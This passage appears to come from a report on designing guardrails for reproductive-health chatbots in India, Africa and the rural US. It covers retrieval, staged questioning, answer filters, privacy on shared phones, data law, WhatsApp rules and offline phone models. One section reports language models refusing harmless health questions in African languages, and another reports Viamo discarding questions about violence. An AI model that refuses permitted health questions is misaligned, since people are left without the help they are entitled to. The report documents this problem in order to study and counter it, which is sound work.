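The order is A, B, C. Adding 60 to each rank reduces the advantage of coming first in one list. A passage that comes tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or 0.029, while one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016.

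MATRI searches for passages with the user's original words and uses an English translation for other steps, such as reranking and checking for emergency symptoms. On the 781 real questions, translating before the search gave slightly worse scores for correctness (1.65 instead of 1.60) and flagging emergencies (1.28 instead of 1.24), where lower is better for both, but the answers matched the user's language slightly more often. These results support searching in the original language, at least with a good multilingual model.

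### The right topic without the warning

All three passages in the example are about swollen feet, but only B contains the warning. If the LLM received only A and C, it would generate advice to rest. That advice would be consistent with approved documents, but the woman could follow it and stay at home with dangerously high blood pressure.

Jha and colleagues distinguish passages that help answer a question from those merely on the same topic. They had an LLM write 100 questions that each needed several passages, 6.5 on average, and label the candidate passages. With MedCPT, the top ten results included at least one useful passage for 88% of questions, but on average only 43% of the useful passages for each question. About two thirds of the other passages checked in the strongest search system's top ten were on the right topic but did not answer the question.

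A generic reranker, MiniLM, did better on this test and found 48% of the useful passages. The team still chose MedCPT because it more often moved danger signs up the list and its answers to the 781 real questions scored better for correctness (1.57 against 1.62, where lower is better) and completeness (1.71 against 1.79). The case for MedCPT is not strong, since MiniLM's answers scored slightly better for flagging emergencies (1.20 against 1.22).

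When preparing the documents, operators can repeat a common symptom's danger signs in every passage about it. This reduces the risk that the search retrieves the reassurance without the warning. The repetition makes the passages longer, and staff have to update every copy when the guidance changes.

A chatbot that relies on retrieval can also leave questions unanswered when its documents do not cover them. This happened with Myna Bolo in the test by Dey and colleagues and with the restricted Azure chatbot in Melbourne.

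### Does retrieval make answers better?

To separate the effects of retrieval and triage, Jha and colleagues ran four versions of MATRI on the 781 questions. All four used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). "Plain" means the LLM answered without documents.

| Measure | Plain | RAG | Plain + triage | RAG + triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
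| Completeness | 1.63 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| Admitting ignorance when appropriate | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Flagging emergencies | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Leaving out unnecessary information | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Cultural fit | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Matching the user's language | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.83 | 1.31 |

RAG alone did not beat plain generation on correctness. GPT-4-Turbo had probably already learned most standard advice about pregnancy, while the RAG version had to rely on passages that were sometimes inadequate. The judge also scored whether the passages contained the information needed to answer, and this was the full system's weakest score, at 1.89. The comparison between RAG and plain generation is slightly uneven, because the judge could check only the RAG answers against passages.

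Retrieval did improve cultural fit, and it may matter more for weaker models. In a separate comparison, experts rated GPT-4-Turbo above the open models Mixtral and LLaMA, and its lead in correctness and completeness was larger without retrieval. A charity that runs a small open model to save money may therefore gain more from retrieval than MATRI did.

Adding triage to RAG improved scores for correctness from 1.57 to 1.39 and for admission of ignorance from 1.42 to 1.23 (lower is better). Completeness was slightly worse, and language match worsened from 1.24 to 1.31, which Jha and colleagues attribute to English-only templates.

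The templates cannot explain all of these changes if, as the expert review suggests, only 17 of the 781 replies used one. Even if each template improved a score from 3 to 1, the average would improve by only 0.04 (17 × 2 ÷ 781), whereas correctness improved by 0.18. Something else must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the instructions to the LLM or the check on its urgency label. Adding a few emergency templates to a RAG system is therefore unlikely to produce the same gain.

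### Making the chatbot ask before it advises

Some limits apply while the LLM is writing. MATRI's tests used a temperature of 0.1, a setting that leaves little randomness in word choice, so the same question should get nearly the same answer each time. This makes errors easier to reproduce but no less likely. A cap on length saves money but can cut off the warning at the end of a reply, as may have happened with the Nepali chatbot whose replies often stopped mid-sentence.

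SARHAchat, a contraceptive-counselling chatbot from the University of North Carolina (UNC), limits the order of the conversation. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SARHAchat*, describe five stages:

1. The chatbot asks what the user wants, her gender and her experience of contraception.
2. It asks about her preferences, such as how often she is willing to use a method and which side effects she would accept.
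3. It asks about her medical history.
4. It recommends suitable methods.
5. It checks her details with her and produces a summary that she can download for a clinician.

Software tracks the current stage of the conversation and moves on according to the woman's replies. The chatbot has to ask about her medical history before it recommends a contraceptive method, because her history can rule out some methods. For example, someone who has migraines with aura should not take the combined pill because it raises her risk of stroke.

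The system keeps the conversation in short-term memory and picks out relevant facts about the user. It uses those facts to look up entries in a long-term store of contraceptive guidance, which experts can edit. It then weighs the user's preferences against her history, following a chain of reasoning designed with health professionals, and adds that reasoning to the final prompt. The LLM, GPT-4, mainly has to explain the recommendation in ordinary language.

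A clinical advisory board decided what content and guardrails SARHAchat needed, according to UNC's *Trust SARHAchat with your reproductive health questions*. The guidance includes the CDC's criteria for who can safely use each contraceptive method.

Medical experts compared SARHAchat with an earlier version that gave ChatGPT a simple prompt along with the user's questions and the documents. They reviewed 169 conversations with each version.

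| Result | Simple prompt | SARHAchat |
|---|---|---|
| Passed for medical safety | 144 (85.2%) | 166 (98.2%) |
| Recommended an unsafe method for that user | 13 | 0 |
| Gave wrong or incomplete critical information | 11 | 3 |
| Left out an essential health question | 1 | 0 |

The simple version also had documents, so the comparison is good evidence that supplying documents is not enough when the right answer depends on the user. But finding no unsafe recommendations in 169 conversations is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%. The conversations came from health professionals testing the chatbot and from simulated patients, not from ordinary users. An operator elsewhere would also have to replace the American guidance and check which methods local clinics have in stock.

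A five-stage sequence suits choosing a contraceptive, but it would frustrate a woman who only wants to know whether she can take a missed pill late. On a weak connection, the conversation may also drop before she reaches the recommendation. A rural service could keep the full sequence for choosing a method and ask only one or two safety questions before answering other questions.

### Filters on the answer

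A filter on the answer can catch mistakes that every earlier control missed, because it checks the text the user is about to read. Some checks are simple, such as MATRI's check of the urgency label, which produced most of its escalations.

Other filters detect forbidden content, such as a drug dose. A rule that blocks every dose would also block correct instructions for emergency contraception, so the operator needs a list of approved exceptions. Guard models can check answers as well as questions, but they are no more reliable with answers than with questions. The *IndicGuard* models correctly labelled 84.1% of answers in Hindi and 81.2% in Gujarati.

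A guard model screens for harmful content, not medical mistakes. If the chatbot tells a woman that emergency contraception works for two weeks after sex, most guard models would probably let the answer through because it is polite and on topic, even though it is wrong. To catch the error, a second model or a person has to compare each claim with the approved passages. This takes more time and money, and it fails if the right passage was never retrieved.

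Answer filters can also detect unwanted refusals. Azime and colleagues trained a small model to recognise refusals in African languages, and it achieved an F1 score above 90, compared with less than 70 for an existing multilingual model. A chatbot could use such a model to detect when it is about to refuse a harmless question, then try again or pass the question to a health worker. The same study found that models often fail to help in African languages because their replies are garbled or incomplete. Operators should check for these replies too, because they also leave the user without an answer.

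Any filter that checks the complete answer adds delay, because the program cannot show any of the reply until the LLM has finished writing it. The delay may be a few seconds on WhatsApp. On a voice call, the operator would have to fill the silence.

### When to use template answers

Template answers give clinicians full control over the wording. They suit questions where a small error could cause serious harm and the right answer rarely depends on the user, such as how to take emergency contraception or where to go after a rape. The chatbot can still send the wrong template if it misinterprets the question.

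Most of the work with templates is in writing and maintaining them. Clinicians have to approve each template in every language, and staff have to update phone numbers, laws and clinic hours. Singh and colleagues describe the Kahi Ankahi Baatein archive, which has about 1,200 distinct questions. Answering all of them in three languages would mean checking about 3,600 texts.

Templates may also discourage users from asking more. Nivi randomly assigned new WhatsApp users to MATRI or to its existing system, which sorts each question by what the user seems to want. Over 14 days, the 14,961 people assigned to MATRI sent an average of 1.14 meaningful messages each, versus 0.73 for the 15,038 assigned to the older system. Similar shares sent at least one message (21.4% with MATRI and 20.2% with the older system), so most of the difference came from people who kept asking. The trial measured use and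 did not assess whether the answers were correct or anyone's health improved.

MATRI combines fixed templates with generated text. In an emergency, it sends only the template, so that nothing distracts from the instruction to get help. When a user needs care the same day, it can add a short generated answer below the template. A sexual health service could do the same when a user reports a burst condom, sending a fixed message about emergency contraception and HIV treatment, followed by a generated answer to the user's question.

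## Protecting users' privacy

A woman who asks a chatbot about abortion may want to hide the question from her husband, the charity's staff and the police. A measure that hides it from one of them may not hide it from the others, so an operator should start by listing who could learn what she asked.

| Who might learn of the question | How | Protection | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative who shares the phone | Chat history, notifications, call log | No unprompted messages, a discreet name, an easy way to delete the chat | In use at Disha Didi (no notifications), effect not measured |
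| A bystander | A spoken answer | Keypad choices, a check that the caller is alone | Keypads in use, effect not measured |
| The messaging platform | Account details, messages that users report | A phone line or the charity's own app | In use, effect not measured |
| The AI supplier | Text sent to the model | Removing names and numbers first, limits on storage in the contract | Proposed |
| The charity's staff | Recordings, messages, phone numbers | Storing identities apart from messages | Pilot planned for 2027 |
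| The state | Orders to the charity or its suppliers | Early deletion | Proposed |

Research offers little help in choosing between these protections. *From Literature to 'ReWA'* (Chowdhury and Sultana, 2025) reviewed 147 papers on reproductive well-being, many of them about technology. It found that researchers often discuss privacy but designers address it inconsistently. It also found very little work on husbands and other family members, who are most likely to pick up a shared phone.

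### On a shared phone

Facebook Messenger saved every message between SnehAI and its users, and anyone who could open the account could read them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a controlling husband who discovers that his wife has been learning about injectable contraception. Some women choose injections because they leave no packet at home, but a husband who read the chat would still find out.

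Notifications can reveal a user's question even if nobody opens the chat. Disha Didi sends none, to keep conversations private from families, according to Women's Media Center's *AI-Powered Chatbots Bringing Sex Education to the Global South*. SnehAI invited new users to subscribe to notifications, and its developers have suggested reminders for people who stop using it. On a family phone, a girl's brother may see a reminder meant for her before she does. But a chatbot that sends no notifications cannot remind a woman that her next injection is due.

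This precaution can fail when the connection is slow. If the answer arrives after the woman has closed WhatsApp and passed the phone on, its first words may appear on the screen. An operator can start each reply with a neutral phrase and put the sensitive part further down, except in emergency templates, where the instruction to go to hospital has to come first.

The chatbot's name appears in the list of chats, so the name should not mention sex. Young women in the communities the chatbot serves chose "Disha Didi", which means an older sister who gives guidance. A discreet name must still be honest, because Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (2026) forbids businesses from misleading people about what they do.

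The main privacy risk with a voice service is that somebody overhears. The caller can make her choices silently on the keypad, but the service still plays the answer aloud. It could prompt her to hold the phone to her ear and press a key when she is alone, then let her stop the playback with any key if somebody comes in.

The call log is another risk. Kahi Ankahi Baatein calls people back, so the phone rings and the log may show the number twice. The log reveals less about why someone called if the number also carries ordinary programmes. For example, Singh and colleagues describe a Gram Vaani line with local news, health information and discussion of social issues, which more than 100,000 people use each month.

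### After the message leaves the phone

WhatsApp encrypts a message on its way to the charity, but the charity's software has to read the message to answer it. If the software uses a hosted language model, it also sends the text to the model's supplier. A model running on the phone would avoid this. The charity can remove names and phone numbers before sending the text, and sign a contract that forbids the supplier to keep the text or train on it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, may have staff review messages that users report.

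Chatbots sometimes rely on services supplied by a government. SUKHSANDESH, as planned, would have sent users' spoken questions to Bhashini, the Indian government's translation platform. Nothing suggests that officials would have listened to the questions, but a woman hiding an abortion would probably want to know that hers would go to a government platform.

WhatsApp normally gives a business the phone number of everyone who writes to it. In 2026 it began to introduce optional usernames. Meta's *Business-scoped user IDs* (2026) explains that when a user has a username, the business receives an ID instead of her number. Each business gets a different ID for the same person, so two unconnected charities cannot use the IDs to match their records.

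This protection has limits. The ID stays the same until the user changes her phone number, so the charity can still link all her messages together. The charity also receives her number if the two have been in contact through that number in the past 30 days. Meta also provides each business with a contact book that stores the numbers of people who message the business. A charity that does not want the numbers has to switch the contact book off, which also deletes the numbers already stored.

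On 1 July 2026, the Indian government told WhatsApp not to introduce usernames until a consultation was complete, because they could help fraudsters and impersonators, as The Pioneer's *Govt seeks pause on WhatsApp usernames* (2026) reports. The government's notice also cited rules on identifying the first sender of a message where the law requires it. WhatsApp agreed to wait within days, according to IANS's *WhatsApp keeps 'username feature' launch on hold* (2026).

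An Indian charity should therefore assume that it will receive every WhatsApp user's phone number and may one day be ordered to hand some over, which it cannot do if it has already deleted them.

### What SnehAI recorded

SnehAI shows how much a health chatbot can record with its users' permission. Dashbot, an outside analytics service, logged menu choices anonymously. It also logged users' gender, which Facebook allowed after reviewing a formal application. The data team at AI for Good, the British company that helped build the chatbot, searched a random sample of 15,000 typed messages for patterns. SnehAI also contributed users' Hinglish messages to a larger pool that improved the Microsoft language service it relied on.

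Wang and colleagues write that SnehAI strictly followed the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. But the designers put the privacy policy at the end of the chatbot's "About me" section to encourage people to talk about health. The policy accounted for 96,305 of 1.43 million recorded interactions, which does not show how many people read or understood it.

Some users asked for Dr Sneha's WhatsApp number or wanted to talk to her in person, although the opening messages were meant to make clear that she was a program. A user who thinks she is confiding in a doctor has not knowingly agreed to let a technology company analyse her messages.

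The tracking was still useful, because without a record of gender the Population Foundation of India might not have discovered how few of SnehAI's users were women. A count of men and women was enough to show this, but other findings, such as that women wrote with less confidence, required the messages themselves. An operator who wants both kinds of finding could keep the counts for everyone and the text for a small sample.

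### Why removing names is not enough

Singh and colleagues report that Kahi Ankahi Baatein's archive stores each question as a link to the caller's recording, a transcript, a version without irrelevant personal details and another without sensitive information. Even after these details are removed from the text, a person from the caller's area who can open the recording might recognise her voice. Moderators from another region would be less likely to recognise her, but they might misunderstand her dialect.

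Text without a name can also identify someone. A hypothetical village of 1,500 people with 18 births per 1,000 people a year has 27 births a year. Because a pregnancy lasts about nine months, about 20 women there are pregnant at once (27 × 9/12). If the writer of a stored message from this village says that she is 24 and seven months pregnant, those details could identify her.

If the pregnancies are spread evenly over nine months and one pregnant woman in ten is 24, each of the other 19 women has a 1 in 90 chance of matching both details. The chance that none of them does is:

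(1 − 1/90)^19 ≈ 0.81

So there is an 81% chance that the message fits only one woman in the village. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| Details in the message | Chance that only one woman fits |
|---|---|
| Month of pregnancy | 11% |
| Month of pregnancy and an age group that includes 40% of pregnant women | 42% |
| Month of pregnancy and exact age | 81% |

One more detail, such as twins or a husband who works in Mumbai, would often be enough to identify her. Removing the village protects her much better than removing her name alone, because in a district of 1.5 million people with the same birth rate, about 225 pregnant women would share her age and month of pregnancy.

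Privacy researchers call a set of records *k*-anonymous if at least *k* people share every combination of identifying details in it. An operator could require *k* to be at least 10. In the village, even recording the trimester instead of the month would leave only about seven women in each group, so the operator would also have to record a larger area instead of the village. The method works for fixed fields such as age and district, but not for free text, in which a woman may mention that her sister-in-law teaches at the village school.

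### Keeping less, for less time

Data minimisation means collecting only what the service needs for a stated purpose. To advise a woman on emergency contraception, a chatbot needs information about how long ago she had sex and whether she takes medicines that interfere with the contraceptive. It does not need her name or marital status. If it needs her village to find the nearest hospital, it can then store only the district.

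The operator stores phone numbers and messages in separate tables, linked by a random ID for each number. Analysts can open only the message table, while a nurse can look up a number when she has to call someone. A thief who copies only the message table does not get the numbers, but anyone with access to both tables can match messages to numbers.

The ID has to be random. If the software calculates it from the phone number with a fixed formula, someone who knows the formula can calculate the ID for every possible number until one matches. Indian mobile numbers have ten digits and begin with 6, 7, 8 or 9, which leaves 4 billion possibilities. A computer testing a million a second would try them all in 67 minutes.

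Deletion periods should depend on what each item is for. Staff can delete a recording once they have checked the transcript. They might delete the link between a number and its ID a month after the user's last message, unless a nurse is still following her case. They can keep counts of questions by topic for years if the groups are large. The operator also has to have backups and any copies held by its suppliers deleted.

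### A planned study in the rural United States

Researchers plan to use several of these measures in a pilot of SARHAchat, a contraceptive-counselling chatbot. Brennan's (2026) study protocol, *Trust-Centered Design and Feasibility Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Conversational Health Tool*, covers people aged 18 to 25 who could become pregnant and live in rural counties of North and South Carolina. The team will interview about 24 people, hold two design sessions with five to eight people each, then pilot the revised chatbot with 75 people.

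There are no results yet. According to the protocol, 14 people have enrolled for interviews. Recruitment for the pilot should begin in January 2027, and Brennan expects to submit the findings for publication in April 2028.

Participants in the pilot will open the chatbot with a study ID. The team will store their email addresses, counties and IP addresses separately from the conversations and never combine the two. It will delete the IP addresses when recruitment closes. Participants can choose ready-made questions instead of typing their own, and the team will tell them not to enter names or exact locations.

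If someone enters a name anyway, staff will remove it from the research data. By then, OpenAI may already have received it, because SARHAchat sends text to GPT-4 through OpenAI's servers. The team also has to collect IP addresses to check that participants live where they say they do.

The pilot will measure trust after a single session. Since everyone will have the same protections, it cannot show which of them made people trust the chatbot. It is also not designed to find out whether relatives discover the conversations, so it will provide little evidence about families in India or Kenya who share a phone.

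### Asking for consent by voice

A phone service can play a short privacy notice for people who cannot read a written policy: "Our health team will hear your question. We delete the recording after 30 days. Press 1 to ask, or 2 to listen without asking." A longer version should be available for anyone who wants to know who runs the service, which companies receive the recording and how to have it deleted sooner.

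A keypress is better than a spoken "yes", which software can mishear and people nearby can overhear. Callers who press 2 should still be able to hear stored answers. Otherwise they would have to give up their privacy to get any help.

Consent given on a shared phone covers only the person who gave it. If a husband accepts the terms, his wife has not agreed to them when she later calls from the same number. The service should therefore repeat the notice at the start of each conversation, although this adds several seconds to every call.

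Using old recordings for a new purpose needs fresh consent. Callers to Kahi Ankahi Baatein recorded their questions to get answers from a gynaecologist, and Singh and colleagues accept that using sensitive data for an AI system would require users' consent. But asking for it could do harm, because if the charity rang an old number, whoever answered might learn that somebody in the house had once called a sexual health line.

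Brennan's team will take spoken consent for the interviews after a researcher explains the study. A caller who hears a recorded notice has nobody to ask about it. Before relying on a recorded notice, an operator should ask a few callers to explain in their own words what they have agreed to.

### Data-protection law and the duty to report

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) treats everyone under 18 as a child and generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before an organisation uses a child's data. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to meet most of their duties. The rules exempt clinics and health professionals from the parental-consent requirement where they need the data to protect a child's health. Few 16-year-olds would ask a parent for permission to read about condoms, so a charity should ask a lawyer whether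 its chatbot qualifies for the exemption.

Kenya's Data Protection Act (2019) classes health information as sensitive and requires a parent's consent for children's data. It allows an exception to the consent requirement for services that exclusively provide counselling or child protection. A chatbot that also answers general health questions may not qualify.

A duty to report can conflict with a promise of confidentiality. As passed in 2012, India's Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act makes sex with anyone under 18 an offence, even between two willing teenagers. Anyone who knows of such an offence must report it, and failing to do so is a crime. In a 2022 ruling that did not deal with chatbots, India's Supreme Court said that doctors who provide an abortion to a minor may leave her name out of the report if she and her guardian ask them to.

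It is less clear whether a charity "knows" something that only its software has read, but a nurse who takes over the conversation certainly knows it. The chatbot should therefore tell a girl about the duty to report before it asks her age or connects her to a nurse. The warning may frighten off a girl who is being abused, but hiding the duty could lead to a police report she never expected. A chatbot can explain contraception without asking for an exact age, and it can tell every user how to get help if somebody is forcing them to have sex.

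### WhatsApp's terms for AI chatbots

Since January 2026, WhatsApp has allowed general-purpose AI assistants from other companies only where the law requires it to. In October 2026 it allowed them in Brazil, Türkiye and 30 European countries, but not in India or Kenya, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

Health chatbots can probably stay on WhatsApp if they keep to their subject. Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants* explains that Meta's ban covers services whose main function is AI, and that businesses can still use AI for defined tasks such as customer support. But the clause that Deccan Herald quotes lets Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which technologies count. A health charity's chatbot that only answers questions about contraception has a stronger case than one that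 will also write a school essay, so refusing off-topic questions helps protect the charity's access to WhatsApp.

Meta's messaging policy also requires a charity running a sexual health service to publish a privacy policy, get permission before it contacts people, and give users of an automated service a clear way to reach a person, such as a phone number. The charity must not send or request health information over WhatsApp where regulations forbid this. Meta bans sexually explicit material and decides what counts as explicit, so the charity should have another way to deliver a diagram of how to put on a condom.

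The policy also forbids sharing information from one customer's chat with another customer. Kahi Ankahi Baatein lets callers listen to answers to other people's questions. A WhatsApp version would be safer if staff wrote the questions.

### Where privacy and care conflict

TRACE can assess whether reduced fetal movement is an emergency because Noora Health's records include the woman's due date. Without the due date on file, a service would have to ask her each time how many weeks pregnant she was. The charity would then store less information about her, but she would have to answer an extra message during a possible emergency, and her answer would remain in the chat on her phone.

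A nurse's call ends the user's anonymity. The nurse learns her number and hears her voice, and people at home may hear the phone ring. Where usernames are available, the charity can send a button that lets the user choose whether to share her number. If she does, the contact card appears in the chat, where a relative could see that she had asked for a call.

The nurse should ask by message when it is safe to ring, and say nothing about health if somebody else answers. If the woman reports heavy bleeding, the nurse should ring at once, because the delay could kill her. Once 24 hours have passed since the user's last message, WhatsApp allows only templates that it has approved in advance, so the charity should have a neutral one ready for follow-ups.

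Staff who check the chatbot's answers for mistakes need stored messages, but not all of them. Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages a day, keeps a random 5% for three months with names removed, and deletes the rest within a month. The sample would grow to about 4,500 messages. If 50 in every 1,000 messages were emergencies, the sample would contain about 225, enough for a useful estimate of how many emergencies the system had missed.

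A woman who deletes a chat to hide it also loses the advice, which she may need again soon. Instructions for a medical abortion, for example, often cover two medicines taken a day or two apart, and she has to watch for danger signs afterwards. If the advice came from a template, the charity can let her request it again with a short number that she can remember, or hear it by phone, without storing her conversation. On WhatsApp, the second copy may cost the charity money, because Meta resumed charging businesses for each reply in October 2026.

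Advice written for her alone is harder to restore because the charity would have to keep the conversation and check that the person asking for it was the woman who had it. On a shared phone, the phone number does not prove that, but a PIN would if she remembers it and nobody has watched her enter it.

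## Working over weak connections and on basic phones

Most of the guardrails described so far run on a server, so they protect a user only while her phone can reach it. Rural connections drop, and many people own a basic phone with no internet. An operator can reach users through text messages, a phone line with interactive voice response (IVR), WhatsApp, or an app that runs a small language model on the phone itself.

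| | Text message | Phone line (IVR) | WhatsApp | App with its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with a phone who can read | Anyone with a phone who speaks a language the line offers | Smartphone owners, including people who cannot read if it accepts voice notes | Owners of phones with about 6 GB of memory or more |
| Cost to the user | One text per question, unless the operator pays | Nothing on a free line, otherwise airtime | Mobile data | A dearer phone and a download that can reach 4 GB |
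| Wait for an answer | Seconds with a signal, hours without | About 3 seconds from a language model, a week from a specialist | Seconds with a signal, hours without | 14 to 43 seconds in tests |
| Traces | Inbox, preview on the screen | Call log, recording on the server | Chat history, notifications | App icon, stored chats |
| What works with no connection | Rereading old texts | Nothing | Rereading or replaying old messages | Stored rules, templates and the model, but no nurse and no updates |

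Text messages work on almost every phone, but people may not read them. In *Context-driven mHealth solutions to improve maternal healthcare uptake in Ethiopia* (2026), a 33-year-old pregnant woman said that messages from the phone company and others fill her inbox, so she deletes them unread and wanted a call instead. Having a smartphone does not guarantee that someone can use a chatbot either. In *Lessons from the Frontier*, Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers (2025) report that everyone in a Peruvian chatbot trial had a phone and mobile data, but several people lacked the skills to use the chatbot.

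### Voice answers for people who cannot read

In Zambia, callers with basic phones can ask a language model questions by voice. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) describes Ask Viamo Anything, which the social enterprise Viamo added to its information line in 2023. ChatGPT answers the question, and a synthetic voice reads the answer aloud. By January 2025, about 36,000 people had asked about 614,000 questions. The service answered 95% of the questions, in three seconds on average. Health was the most common subject, and many of the health questions were about sexually transmitted infections and sexuality.

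These figures show demand, but Deshpande reports no test of whether the answers were correct. The Zambian service works only in English, the first language of about 2% of the population. Callers get ten free calls a month and then pay, so a health service that copied this model should offer emergency advice on a number that is always free.

Viamo also discards questions it considers harmful or sensitive, including some about violence. Yet gender-based violence was the most common topic among the recorded messages callers chose on the same line, at 24%. A filter that dropped every question about violence would turn away many of the line's callers.

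People who shared a phone told interviewers they felt safe because nobody could connect their number to a particular question. But the service builds a profile of each repeat caller from their calls. On a family phone, that profile would mix several people's information, so an answer to a husband could draw on something his wife had asked. The safe default is not to keep profiles based on health questions.

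WhatsApp can also carry spoken questions and answers. Anand's *How a Chatbot Builds Women's Agency* describes Seema, a 28-year-old who had never been to school and could not read. She sent ARMMAN's pregnancy chatbot a voice note in Hindi, received the answer as text and audio, and played the audio immediately. Staff were introducing her to the service in a hospital at the time, so this doesn't show that she would have managed alone. For sexual health questions, the chatbot should let users turn the text off, because a relative who can read might find it.

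Whether people do better with speech or with a keypad depends on the software. Dalmia and colleagues cite older research in which callers preferred pressing keys to using poor speech recognition, and another study in which a carefully designed speech system helped more people finish their task, whether or not they could read well. There is little evidence specific to sexual health. *Breaking barriers* describes a South African app for HIV-prevention counselling that 100 people tried as text only, but only 30 tested the later version with speech input and output.

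A phone line also needs a steady signal, and often staff to answer calls. *A qualitative, participatory study to identify barriers and facilitators to women's uptake*, a study of health hotlines in Malawi and Mozambique, describes a woman named Ana who called four times. Nobody answered the first three calls. On the fourth, the connection was too poor for her to talk to the agent, and she did not try again the next day.

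In Nigeria, a trial that began in June 2025 lets 100 community health workers call a language model from basic phones. According to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), medical experts read each transcript within an hour. If an answer was unsafe, an expert phones the health worker, and the team then tries to reach the patient. PATH does not seem to have published results yet. Calling back is a useful guardrail for people without internet access, but an hour is too long for a woman who is bleeding heavily.

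### A warning cut off at the end

Suppose a woman texts that her period is late and her belly hurts. The chatbot writes this 123-word answer:

> A late period is common and often harmless. Stress, illness, weight loss, breastfeeding and some contraceptives can all delay it. Mild cramps are common just before a period starts. If you have had sex in the past few weeks, you could be pregnant, even if you used a condom. A pregnancy test from a pharmacy or clinic, used as the packet instructs, is reliable from the first day of a missed period. If the result is negative and your period has still not come, it is best to repeat the test after a week. You need hospital care immediately if you have strong pain low in your belly, pain in your shoulder, heavy bleeding or fainting, because a pregnancy may be growing outside the womb.

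The answer is nearly 700 characters long, and a single text message holds 160. If the software cuts the answer off at that limit, the message ends "Mild cramps are also common ju". The woman gets the reassurance without the warning, and she may stay at home with an ectopic pregnancy. Sending the whole answer as five linked texts costs more, and the warning would be in the last two.

A safer version puts the urgent instruction first and fits in 147 characters:

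> Go to hospital NOW if you have strong belly pain, shoulder pain, heavy bleeding or fainting. If not, take a pregnancy test. Call 12345 free to learn more.

This version leaves out the causes of a late period, the point about condoms and, most importantly, the advice to repeat a negative test, which the recording on the free line should include. For shared phones, the operator could also replace "take a pregnancy test" with "call for the rest of this answer", but a woman who could not get through would then not be told to take a test.

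A single text message in Hindi script holds only 70 characters, and a single Hindi character in an English message lowers that message's limit to 70 too. The operator should therefore write a short version in each language instead of translating the English message and cutting it.

The same order helps in longer replies, because a user may lose her connection or stop reading. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) applies this order to an offline maternal-health app that the Nigerian organisation HelpMum is developing. When a woman needs care, the app's rules require it to put the instruction to seek care before any background or minor questions.

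### Late replies, failed checks and old answers

Over a weak connection, a correct emergency reply can come too late. If a woman with no signal writes at ten at night that she is bleeding heavily, and her phone doesn't send the message until two in the morning, she waits four hours even if the chatbot replies within seconds. The operator should send every new user a list of danger signs and the nearest hospital's number, so that the advice is on their phone before they need it. The list should tell users not to wait for a reply if they have any of the signs.

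If WhatsApp has not confirmed delivery of an emergency reply after two minutes, the software can call the user and play a recorded instruction, since a call sometimes gets through where mobile data does not. Replies should give deadlines as a specific day and time instead of the time remaining. If a message arrives a day late, "take the pill by Friday evening" is still right, but "you have two days left to take the pill" is wrong.

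A safety check can time out even when the user's signal is good, because the charity's server may lose its connection to the company that runs the model. The software must then either send an unchecked answer or send nothing, and both can do harm. If the check times out for 20 of 1,000 messages, and 5% of messages describe emergencies, then probably one of those 20 does too.

The safe default is to send a template stored on the charity's server, with the danger signs, a number to call and a promise to answer later. The software should mark the user's message as unchecked, not as harmless, and check it again as soon as it can. This would matter a great deal for MATRI, which relied on the language model's urgency label for most of its escalations.

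Advice stored on a phone can go out of date without anyone noticing. If a hospital changes its phone number or a clinic stops offering a contraceptive, an offline app still shows the old information. If each phone has a 10% chance of connecting on any day, about 48% of phones will still have the old answer a week after the correction (0.9^7), and about 4% will have it after a month (0.9^30).

Each stored answer should have an expiry date, and answers about phone numbers, laws and clinic services should expire soonest. After that date, the app should display a warning that the information may be old and give another way to check it. Danger signs and the instruction to go to hospital should never expire, because they rarely change and removing them would be worse than showing a slightly old version. HelpMum's app makes corrections easier by storing its medical content separately from users'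 chats, so staff can replace the content without affecting the chats.

### Running the model on the phone

An app that runs its language model on the phone avoids most of these delays. Developers shrink the model to fit in the phone's memory by storing its parameters with less numerical precision, a method called quantisation.

Crane AI Labs field-tested EaseHealth, an app for health workers, in Luweero District, Uganda. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* reports that 268 health workers at 15 facilities agreed to take part, and that the team recorded at least 87 assessments in five days, all offline. An answer took 40 seconds on a phone with 8 GB of memory. The app never gives doses. During a difficult four-hour delivery, it flagged eclampsia, a dangerous complication that causes seizures, and the midwife ran checks and ruled it out, which a woman alone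 at home could not have done. The account gives no accuracy figures from the field. According to it, the main obstacle to wider use was that most of the health workers' own phones had too little memory.

HelpMum's tests suggest that 6 GB of memory is enough to run the app offline and 4 GB is too little. On a 6 GB Samsung phone, the app answered all nine test requests, with a median wait of 14.3 seconds. On a simulated 4 GB phone, the same model, Gemma 4 E2B, failed while loading. A smaller model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, loaded, but after ten minutes it had not finished its first full answer using retrieved documents. It was also much worse at using what the user had said earlier, scoring 2.18 out of 4 against Gemma's 3.89. A model that fails to use an earlier mention of pregnancy may treat a severe headache as a minor complaint.

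Answering questions on the phone itself can improve privacy because they need not go to the charity or an AI supplier. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) presents an app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that sends no questions off the device. But working offline does not guarantee this. HelpMum's app saves chats while there is no connection and sends them to its server afterwards. An operator should ask users before sending saved chats, and let them delete the chats first.

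Smaller models give harmful answers more often. Ren tested models of several sizes, without retrieved documents, on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. An LLM judge rated 26% of answers from a 2-billion-parameter model as harmful, compared with 16% from the 4-billion-parameter model in the app and between 6% and 9% from models with 26 to 33 billion parameters, which are too large for a phone.

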